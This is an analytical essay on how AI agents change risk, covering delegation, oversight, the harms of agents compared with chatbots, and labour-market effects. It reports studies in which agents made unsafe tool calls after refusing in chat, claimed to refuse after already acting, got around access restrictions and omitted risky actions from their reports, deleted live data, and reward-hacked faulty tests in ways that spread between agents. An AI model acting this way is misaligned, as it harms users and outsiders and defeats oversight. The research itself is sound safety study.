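A benchmark shows only the improvement from 10 errors to 4, because it keeps the tasks fixed and usually has no human reviewer. A firm that delegates five times as much to the same improved agent and checks its work less carefully ends up with 60 errors.

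Writing 1 for the old situation and 2 for the new one, uncaught errors increase whenever

(D₂ ÷ D₁) × (m₂ ÷ m₁) > e₁ ÷ e₂.

In the example, the agent's error rate falls by a factor of 2.5, but delegation rises by a factor of 5 and the share of errors missed by a factor of 3. Together these increases multiply harm by 15, which outweighs the improvement. If their product had been less than 2.5, the better agent would have reduced the harm. Whether a better agent raises or lowers risk thus depends on how much delegation and missed errors increase, which most agent papers don't measure.

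The figure of 60 also makes delegation look slightly worse than it may be, because people may have done the other 4,000 tasks before and made mistakes too. If clerks let an error through in 2 percent of those tasks, they produced 80 errors, and the old total was 90. Delegating everything then lowers the total to 60. If clerks let an error through in only 1 percent, the old total was 50, and delegating everything raises it. Delegation makes no difference to the total if the clerks' error rate was 1.25 percent.

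Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that someone must make this kind of comparison before an AI system replaces an existing process. They also note that the right answers are often unavailable, because outcomes arrive late or cost too much to check. Many firms have probably never counted their clerks' mistakes. And if nobody would otherwise have done the 4,000 tasks, such as chasing tiny refunds, there are no old mistakes to subtract. In that case, all 50 extra errors are new, and so is any value from the extra work.

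### Do people check better agents less?

The most direct evidence concerns programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that users increasingly let the agent run without approving each action as they gained experience. Anthropic thinks this suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may only have switched to the settings they preferred.

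The same users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Someone who watches for odd behaviour may catch more serious errors than someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. The figures show a change in how people review, but not whether more mistakes get through. They also compare new users with experienced ones, not a worse agent with a better one.

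Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve many actions stop looking closely at them. If that is right, the share of errors that reviewers miss can rise as a firm delegates more work, even if its review rules stay the same. A clerk who has to approve five times as many payments will probably read each one less carefully.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that when automation moves people from operating a system to monitoring it, they become less able to step in if it fails unexpectedly. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) applies this observation to agents.

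There is firmer evidence that people delegate more. Anthropic reports that on the code-sharing site GitHub, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. The rise can't be attributed to any single paper, since agents also became better known and companies promoted them heavily. Of the two responses in the worked example, growing delegation has decent support, but a threefold rise in missed errors is only a guess.

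Some methods affect review even when nobody becomes complacent. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) presents agents that observe, reason and act at the same time so they can respond faster. Its ethics statement warns that such an agent may take a harmful action before slower monitoring can intervene. The invoice agent, for example, could send the payment while a second program was still checking the supplier's name. An author can predict this risk from the method alone.

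### Longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* shows why it can be risky to give a reliable agent longer tasks with less oversight, even though this is the intended use. Its experiments cover ten models that anyone can download and 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, grouped by how long each would take a person. On average, the models succeeded 76.3 percent of the time on tasks of up to five minutes and 52.1 percent of the time on tasks of two hours or more.

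GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on short tasks, at 94.9 percent, but not on the longest, where it succeeded 66.7 percent of the time. A firm that chose it for its record on short tasks and then gave it the longest ones would see failures rise from about one in 20 to one in three. The error rate in the formula therefore depends on task length as well as the agent, and it can rise because people trust the agent with longer tasks.

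This is less of a concern for the clerk's employer than for a software company. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, document processing fell from 0.74 to 0.71 between the shortest and longest tasks, while software fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The experiments left out the leading closed models and didn't test how people respond to a more reliable agent. *Beyond pass@1* recommends more human oversight where more is at stake. That advice is sensible, but a firm that bought a reliable agent to spend less on oversight may not want to follow it.

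### Repeated mistakes

The method in *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) changes the pattern of errors as well as the number. The agent writes a program for a task and stores it. For similar tasks, it reruns the program with new inputs, so the language model doesn't have to work through every step. On 5,000 school maths problems built from 100 templates, the agent could reuse a program 92.6 percent of the time. It got 98.3 percent of the answers right, compared with 97.3 percent for an ordinary agent using the same model, and cost about a seventh as much.

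The drawback, according to their ethics statement, is that a stored program "can repeat a wrong action across many inputs". Their own results contain examples. In one set of tests, the agent had to fill in up to 100 records in office software, and longer batches mostly repeated the same mistake on more records. At least 87.5 percent of the wrong entries were in a field that the agent got wrong on 80 percent or more of the records that needed it.

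Qi and colleagues reduce this danger by having the agent try each program on variations of the task before storing it. In batches of 30 records, the agent filled in 63.9 percent correctly with this check and none without it, while an ordinary agent got 53.3 percent right. One unchecked program ignored its input and entered the same values every time. These tests used only a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change with others.

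The formula for uncaught errors gives only an average, so it can't show this difference. Suppose one agent makes scattered mistakes on 1 percent of 1,000 invoices, and another has a 1 percent chance of storing a bad program that gets all 1,000 wrong. Both make ten mistakes on average. A clerk who checks 20 invoices at random has only about an 18 percent chance of finding any of the scattered mistakes, but would be certain to notice the bad program. The second agent is therefore much safer if the clerk checks before the payments go out, but if nobody checks, it may one day cause the firm to pay every supplier the wrong amount.

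Qi and colleagues recommend that a person review stored programs before the programs take consequential actions. Some faults are easy to see in the code. According to its opening notes, one word-puzzle program was supposed to find the second-longest word, but a setting a few lines later made it look for the longest. This information would be useful to a manager, although an author could truthfully say that all agents share the risk of wrong entries.

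### If each paper makes almost no difference

An author might accept all of this but reply that one paper among thousands has no noticeable effect on any firm or clerk. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed this kind of reasoning in a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) on mistakes in moral arithmetic. He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. When all of them have pressed, the victims are in agony, yet each torturer can say that nobody would have noticed the difference without that one press.

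Parfit thought that the torturers clearly act wrongly, and that it is a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm, at least when the person knows this and expects enough others to join in. Agent researchers know that others are publishing, and those who make the common-risk claim say so.

Shelly Kagan gave a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). Kagan doubted that a long series of unnoticeable changes could lead from mild pain to agony. If the victims honestly reported how they felt after each press, their report would have to change at some point. Nobody knows in advance which press will change it, so each torturer risks causing a noticeable harm, and the expected harm of a single press is not zero.

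Kagan's answer suits agent research because firms tend to change their review in steps. A manager might decide to stop checking payments once the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 200. Most papers would improve the agent without reaching that threshold, and then one small improvement would end the checks. If reaching the threshold takes 100 equal improvements, and an author has no idea how many have already happened, the chance that this paper ends the checks is 1 in 100. An author whose agent still fails most of its tasks could fairly argue that the chance is much lower.

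This calculation works less well when another paper would soon have had the same effect. Parfit also describes a case like this, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither made the outcome worse, given what the other did, but together they killed someone. Williams and colleagues offer a legal parallel in which a worker spends time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

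A discussion under the blog post *marginal risk is bs*, which attacks the idea of marginal risk as an excuse, suggests a way to quantify this. If three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing some disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without any one of them it would be 96 percent, so each can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. These contributions total 9.6 points, which leaves the other 89.6 points of risk unaccounted for.

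Unlike torture, most agent papers also do some good. If better agents help people on balance, Parfit's argument gives no reason to stop publishing these papers. It does remove one excuse for not discussing harm, which is that each paper contributes too little to matter. Small contributions can still add up to a large harm, and the same excuse would make a paper's benefits too minor to list.

### A common-risk statement that readers could check

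An author can't forecast what every firm will do with a method, but can say what the claim depends on. Using only their own results, Huang and colleagues could have replaced their claim about inherited risks with something like this:

With the same tools and permissions, compression reduces the text of the agent's actions by 27.1 percent on trivia questions and 2.9 percent on website tasks. This makes repetitive tool calls cheaper, so people may delegate more of them. The method assumes that reviewers see each tool call in full, without the shortened symbols, but the experiments did not include human reviewers. The compressed agent should make no more errors per task than the uncompressed one. Repeated runs on the same tasks would disprove this if the compressed agent made more incorrect tool calls. Even if it does not, total errors could rise if people delegate many more tasks or check them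 less.

This is shorter than the average NeurIPS statement from 2020, and it still lets the authors say that they expect no more errors per task than before. Another research group could test that claim by running both agents several times, which would also make up for the single runs in the original paper. The last sentence can't be tested in a laboratory, but a firm that installed the agent could test it by counting the invoices it delegates and having a second person recheck a sample of those the clerk has approved.

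## Do systems that act do different harm from systems that answer?

The formula for uncaught errors counts a wrong sentence and a wrong payment as one error each. The two may not do the same harm, because the clerk can still catch the wrong sentence before any money is paid.

Researchers could measure how much this matters with a fairly simple experiment that gives the same model the same task with and without tools, but few have done so. Most compare agents with other agents or collect reports of accidents, which shows what agents do but not what a chatbot would have done instead.

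### Tools that read and tools that act

Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for *How are AI agents used?* All used the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. When 14 experts labelled 100 tools each, they agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

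Action tools made up only 36 percent of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 percent in sixteen months. The number of published packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures measure interest more than use. Stein counted a download whenever someone installed a package, whether or not an agent called its tools, and had no access to the tools that companies build for their own use. About 90 percent of the downloads were for software development, so the trend mostly reflects what programmers do and may not hold for other work, such as accounting.

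Stein distinguished harms that agents have caused from harms they might cause, but did not measure harm or compare agents with chatbots. Mistakes by single agents have already deleted live databases and exposed patient records. Structural risks, such as many agents withdrawing money from banks at the same moment, are still "mostly theoretical", so warnings about them in impact statements are largely speculative.

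### The same request with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, directly compared how models behave when they only answer and when they can act. They wrote harmful and harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each one to five open models in three versions. The first was a plain chat message. The second came with tools, such as one for making a wire transfer or changing a student's grade. The third added pressure, using wording people use to get around a model's safeguards. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it left out a required approval.

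In chat, the models refused between 44 and 76 percent of the harmful requests. Once they had tools, they made unsafe tool calls for between 10 and 52 percent of the requests they had refused in chat, even without the added pressure. Compared with neutral instructions, safety reminders in the model's instructions cut the figure from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3-14B, the worst of the five.

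This is good evidence that a refusal in chat doesn't guarantee a refusal with tools. It is weaker evidence that tools make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, because the measure includes only requests the model refused in chat and can therefore only detect a change for the worse. Across all the harmful requests, three of the five models made unsafe tool calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. Gemma failed to refuse 37 percent of the requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 17 percent. These rates aren't fully comparable, since a model can fail to refuse and still write something harmless. The requests in the tool versions also specified particular tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities.

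Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat requests and found a pattern associated with refusing. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The weaker pattern therefore explains only part of the gap.

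The models in this test were small or medium-sized. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs. In some runs, the model refused a request in its final message after it had already made the forbidden tool call. Even when the instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times. This is a problem for oversight, because a manager who read only the final message would think that nothing had happened. Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within the same run and had no separate chat version, so their result doesn't show that tools made the models less safe.

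### Describing a risk and avoiding it

A model may also take an action that it can identify as dangerous. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) took 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky in a simulated environment, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they were important. They turned each run into three tests and gave all the tests to nine models.

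| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Read a short description of the action and judge whether it was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Read the full record of the run and judge whether it was risky | 78% on average |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky action and continue safely | 13% on average |

The drop is large, but the tests aren't equally hard. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks for knowledge and identification. To pass the execution test, a model had to get the highest of four safety scores from another language model that judged it. Tang and colleagues also chose scenarios in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13 percent success rate doesn't apply to ordinary work.

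Even so, the same models often took risks that they could describe when asked. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because most safety training uses conversations. More capable models were no better at avoiding the risks they had identified, although the models in the study date from early 2025 or before.

The model's safety knowledge was still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18 to 80 percent when a second copy of the model criticised each proposed action before the agent took it. In an impact statement, a base model's good answers to safety questions are poor evidence of what an agent built on it will do.

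### When something ordinary breaks

Some of the clearest differences between agents and chatbots appear when there is no attacker and the user has asked for nothing harmful. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested agents under these conditions. They gave the agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a document from a website, and then caused an error, such as a missing file or a refused request.

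In 1,297 of 2,000 such runs, or 65 percent, the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high risk. Agents searched through unrelated files, got around access restrictions and wrote to strangers without permission. They left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the researchers found only one medium-risk behaviour and no high-risk ones, so the jobs themselves didn't cause the risky behaviour.

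The 65 percent applies only to runs with a fault. The agents could not complete many of these runs as requested, and they had generous permissions, so the rate in a well-run office should be much lower. A language model did most of the grading. A second model regraded 150 of the bad runs and agreed in 82 percent of cases that something had gone wrong.

Jha and colleagues compared agents with and without faults and did not test chatbots. Their categories still allow a partial comparison, because a chatbot can also do what two of the thirteen describe: make false claims and give the user unsafe instructions. In their counts for GPT-5, the model they tested most, these two categories made up about one in six of the medium- and high-risk behaviours. Nearly all the rest required access to files, websites or email.

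A chatbot that can't find a document may invent its contents, which is bad for the user, while an agent in the same position may bother a stranger. The agent can hurt people other than the user because of the same persistence that makes it useful. Five of the thirteen behaviours became steadily more common in newer and larger OpenAI models, although the number of runs per model was fairly small.

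Evidence from real accidents suggests the same. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing its job and missed an ordinary hazard.

The best-known incident that Wang and colleagues studied occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues rebuilt this and 95 other incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the suspected cause. Agents using five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with at most 1 percent when the cause was absent.

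A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm that each of the five models caused. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left most of the harm in place. The models could evidently avoid the danger once someone pointed it out, which fits what Tang and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues also had no chatbot for comparison, since they compared an environment with a hazard to one without it. A chatbot could have advised a programmer to run the same command, and a hurried programmer might have followed the advice. Losing a database is not a new kind of harm, but the agent ran the command itself, which removed the moment when the programmer might have remembered that the database was live.

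This is one reason why *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public record of such cases, classes agent failures as "system failures", in which a model's behaviour combines with the passwords and permissions somebody gave it. Replit's agent, for example, could delete a database only because it had access to it. This supports researchers who leave some of the discussion to the deployer.

### Harm that nobody can undo

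People can delete or ignore a bad answer, but they can't always undo what an agent has done. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Some loss was permanent in 40 percent of the cases where the reports showed whether the damage could be repaired. In 68 percent of the cases where the reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

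These percentages come from people who noticed a problem and reported it, so they don't measure how often agents damage files. They also don't cover chatbots, but text alone can't easily cause permanent loss unless a person acts on it.

Human approval helps less than one might expect. Zhong and colleagues point out that an approval request shows the agent's command but not what it will do to the user's files. A programmer who approves a routine command may have no practical way of knowing that it will also change files elsewhere. Researchers who recommend human approval in their impact statements rarely mention that the person may be unable to judge the request.

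### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether bad behaviour can spread this way, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and analysis before running it.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could still cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required.

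Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

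Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had passed the check. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

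The cheating spread on only one of the two problems that Vaid used in the networks, and every agent followed the rule on the other. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments that included it, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming.

Both sides of Vaid's comparisons are agents, so none of them tests a chatbot. Some of the results for agents working alone do suggest what might happen in a single chat, however:

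- When Vaid showed lone agents an example of a working cheat without saying where it came from, the number who cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.
- When Vaid told lone agents only that the system would accept code that passed the tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group of team agents with an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 did.
- Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent.

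The weakness therefore exists in a single conversation, where a model tends to go along with whatever is presented as acceptable in the text it is given. A user who pastes a dishonest expense claim into a chat and asks for another like it may well get one. But the effect largely ends with the conversation unless a person takes the text somewhere else, whereas agents in the networks passed the cheat on without human help.

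This matters only for agent papers whose methods keep a shared record. A paper on shortening one agent's tool calls can reasonably leave the subject out. *PhGPO* stores successful sequences of tool calls for agents to reuse, and Qi and colleagues' agents store whole programs. If an automatic check wrongly counts a cheat as a success, the cheat could reach every later agent through such a store. Nobody has tested this in either system, but the possibility is foreseeable from their designs.

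### What developers worry about

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) bases its comparison between agents and ordinary language models on interviews with 35 developers at IBM who build agents for customers or staff. The interviewers asked which risks concerned the developers and how those risks related to the product being an agent.

The developers described most of their concerns as known problems that agents make worse. Inaccuracy came up most often (19 of the 35), because errors build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task correctly only 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰), compared with 98 percent for a chatbot that answers a single question with the same accuracy.

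Sixteen developers mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information. Eight worried that agents would break the rules set for them, and another eight that nobody would know who was responsible for an agent's action. One developer thought the office worker using the agent was to blame if it failed, since it was "just a tool". Another said that a company wouldn't want to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. Responsibility is usually easier to assign with a chatbot, because somebody read the answer and decided to act on it.

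Job losses and the privacy of end users ranked low, although surveys show that the public worries about both. Lee and colleagues think the developers were aware of these risks, but the developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product or the business. Fifteen of them said that some risks belonged to another team or fell outside their job. This is a further reason to doubt that people closer to deployment will discuss what methods papers leave out.

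Developers reduced risk mainly by making their products less like agents. They asked users to confirm important actions, gave the agent fewer tools and easier problems, or replaced its choices with a fixed sequence of steps. Twelve developers complained that safeguards made the agent perform worse. Many agent papers try to remove these limits by letting agents explore more or work longer without help. An author whose method removes such limits could say which usual safeguards it makes harder to keep.

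Lee and colleagues interviewed developers at one company and recruited only those who had already dealt with such risks, so developers elsewhere may notice fewer of them. The counts also reflect what people mentioned in an hour-long interview, not how often anything went wrong.

### Imagined risks at work

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took a broader view of the workplace in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, but their numbers need even more care. They gave a language model descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks and had it write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent did or assisted with each task. They then asked 45 workers to rate 450 of these scenarios for their own jobs. The workers found them plausible, with an average score of 4.03 out of 5.

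The largest group, at 30.6 percent, was wrong actions by agents, such as misreading data or giving bad recommendations. The loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent was second, at 21.3 percent. Because these percentages come from what a small OpenAI model from 2024 wrote when prompted, they don't measure how common the harms are, and a different prompt could easily have produced a different ranking.

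Almost all the scenarios about lost skills (97 percent) involved an agent that helps a worker rather than replacing one. So did about 70 percent of those about wrong actions, where a person was present and relied on what the agent produced. A chatbot could cause much of this harm too, because a worker can rely on its answers and gradually stop thinking about the problem. Lost skills are therefore a poor example of a harm that only agents cause, though an agent that takes over the whole task leaves the worker even less to practise on.

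Only 1 percent of the scenarios involved someone losing their job, and nearly all of those were about agents that replace a worker. This low figure doesn't show that job loss is unlikely, because the model assessed one task at a time, and people usually lose their jobs when several of their tasks disappear together.

### Which harms are new, and which an author could foresee

Judged against a chatbot, most of these harms are old in kind. Action makes them larger, faster or harder to reverse.

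| Harm | In a chat | When the system acts | New in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | A person can check before doing anything | The mistake takes effect, and later steps build on it | No, but larger |
| Help with harmful requests | The model explains what to do | The model does it, sometimes after refusing the same request in chat | No, but larger |
| Lost or leaked data | Someone has to follow bad advice or share the data | The agent deletes or sends data itself, sometimes for good | No, but larger |
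| Fading skills | People rely on answers | People hand over whole tasks | No |
| Unclear responsibility | Whoever acted on the answer is usually responsible | Nobody may have decided on the action | Partly |
| Intrusions on outsiders | Rare, unless the user passes something on | The agent contacts strangers or gets around restrictions to finish a task | Mostly |
| Cheating that spreads | Largely ends with the conversation | Passes from agent to agent through shared work | Yes |

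None of these harms is new compared with existing agents, since each has already appeared in agents that people use or test. But Huang and colleagues chose a plain language model as their comparison, and the last two rows of the table are then enough to make the claim of no new harm false for agents in general.

Authors can foresee some of this better than the rest. Who takes the blame for a wrong payment and whether the agent can reach the live database both depend on the firm. But authors know which tools their method needs, whether its agents share a memory, and whether it encourages them to retry after a failure.

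Authors who train a model can also check whether the training itself makes it more likely to carry out harmful tasks. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless agent tasks became better at those tasks and also more likely to carry out harmful ones. After training on programming tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 33 percent more on a test of ordinary tasks. On a separate safety test, it completed 28 percent more harmful tasks and refused 17 percent fewer.

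A later experiment, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), found something similar with Llama 3.3 70B. In a simulated office scenario, the original model leaked confidential information 4.6 percent of the time, which rose to 15.5 percent after training on harmless examples of tool use. The same models showed no sign of scheming in other tests, so the damage was fairly narrow.

These results are a reason to test for this effect, though they don't show that every method has it. Huang and colleagues, who reported no dual-use concerns, could have given their model the same harmful requests before and after training, with tools available both times. If the model had still refused them after training, they would have had some evidence for their answer.

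Such a test might even have given Kumar and colleagues a favorable result, because a model that makes fewer tool calls has fewer chances to make an unsafe one. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the model with the lowest rate of unsafe calls had that low rate mainly because it rarely called tools. Every call it did make in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

Cost is only a small obstacle. Wang and colleagues have released their rebuilt incidents for anyone to use, and running them on a new model costs between 54 cents and 47 dollars.

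## Do better agents change people's work?

An author can test fairly easily whether training has made an agent more willing to do harm. No such test exists for how a better agent affects clerks' work, because that also depends on prices, managers and customers. Economists have looked for the effects of AI in payroll and hiring records. The main studies have found no mass job losses so far, but their findings conflict on whether AI has already made it harder for young people to find work.

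### From a benchmark score to a job

A higher benchmark score leads to someone losing work only if four conditions hold. The agent must be able to do the task as it occurs in a real office, and do it for less than a person costs. Firms must then adopt the agent and end up needing fewer hours of human work in total.

Many gains don't carry over to real tasks. Huang and colleagues' compression method, for example, helped far more with trivia questions, which aren't part of a clerk's job, than with websites. Most jobs also involve more than one task. A clerk who processes invoices also takes suppliers' phone calls and knows which suppliers always forget the discount, so an agent that processes invoices perfectly still takes over only part of the job.

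An agent that can do the task may still cost more than it saves, so a modest improvement can matter a great deal if it makes the agent worth buying. In the earlier example, each invoice the agent closes saves the clerk 10 minutes, even counting the time spent checking. At 30 euros an hour, that is worth 5 euros. An agent that closes 60 percent of invoices therefore saves an average of 3 euros per invoice, and one that closes 75 percent saves 3.75 euros. If each agent costs 3.50 euros per invoice to run, only the better one is worth buying.

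Firms can also be slow to adopt profitable technology, or adopt it and gain little from it. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a survey of some 7,000 firms by the Banque de France, the French central bank. At the start of 2026, 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Only 31 percent of those users, or about one firm in five overall, had seen any gain in productivity. The most common use was in support functions, where the clerk works, but 38 percent of firms said a lack of uses was the main obstacle to using it more.

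A firm that adopts the agent successfully may still need as many people if its workload grows enough. With an agent that closes 75 percent of invoices, the clerk spends 75 hours on every 1,000 invoices instead of 200, and would be as busy as before only if the firm received about 2,670 invoices for every 1,000 it receives now. That is unlikely, since firms don't order more supplies just because paying for them is easier. But if programs become much cheaper, customers may want many more of them, and programmers could stay busy.

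The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the same two opposing effects and concludes that existing studies can't determine the net effect. Demand usually grows because prices fall, but the firms that Genre and Parpais describe did not expect to cut their prices significantly. They expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

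### The Remote Labor Index

Most agent benchmarks consist of short tasks that researchers wrote as tests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring automation because it uses work that somebody has already paid for. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on Upwork and include game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work the freelancer delivered. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

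An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, judging whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed scoring sheets, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

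In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of a model released in November 2026, reports a rate of 41.3 percent for that model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The argument that agents are too weak to affect freelancers no longer holds, though it was sound in October 2025.

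The increase matters more to a client than the percentages may suggest. A client who tries an agent first has to pay for the attempt, check the result, and hire a freelancer anyway if the work is bad. This saves money on average if

a + c < q × h,

where a is the cost of the attempt, c the cost of checking it, q the chance that it succeeds and h the freelancer's price. For a 200-dollar project, a success rate of 2.5 percent leaves 5 dollars for the attempt and the check together, which is hardly enough to open the files. A rate of 41.3 percent leaves almost 83 dollars.

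Mazeika and colleagues measure cost by what they call autoflation, the percentage by which the whole set of projects becomes cheaper if each one goes to the person or agent that can do it acceptably for the least money. Suppose three projects cost 200, 300 and 500 dollars, and an agent can do only the cheapest one, for 10 dollars. The total falls from 1,000 to 810 dollars, so autoflation is 19 percent. The measure leaves out what the client spends on failed attempts and on detecting the failures, so it makes agents look somewhat cheaper than they are.

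The automation rate gives every project equal weight, although the expensive ones cost much more than the rest. If all the projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed were in the cheaper half, they would be worth less than 14 percent of the total. The index also leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear. Freelance projects come with a written brief and all the necessary files, whereas the clerk often has to find out what the problem is before solving it.

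The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time, but agreeing was easier when nearly every project failed. They may agree less often now that two in five pass.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The index measures what agents can do, but seeing how firms have responded requires employment records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

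The results are reassuring for most workers. Employment in these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no sign of job losses across the economy.

People aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people employed in each in 2022, there were later 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the rest. The study's best-known figure, 19 percent, is how much lower 89 is than 110. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

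The gap in young people's employment arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more, and base pay did not change in the same way. More experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its model Claude to do, which separates requests that replace a worker's effort from those that support it. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where the requests replaced effort.

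One possible explanation is that language models are good at knowledge people have written down, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and worse at what people learn from experience. Firms used to hire beginners partly for routine work that somebody else could check. In the accounts department, the firm might keep an experienced clerk but stop hiring junior ones. If firms stop hiring beginners, eventually nobody will be experienced enough to check the agent.

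Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They give several reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, although AI could be having its effect through education. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the firms in the sample are larger than average.

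The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, which supports an AI effect. It also remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

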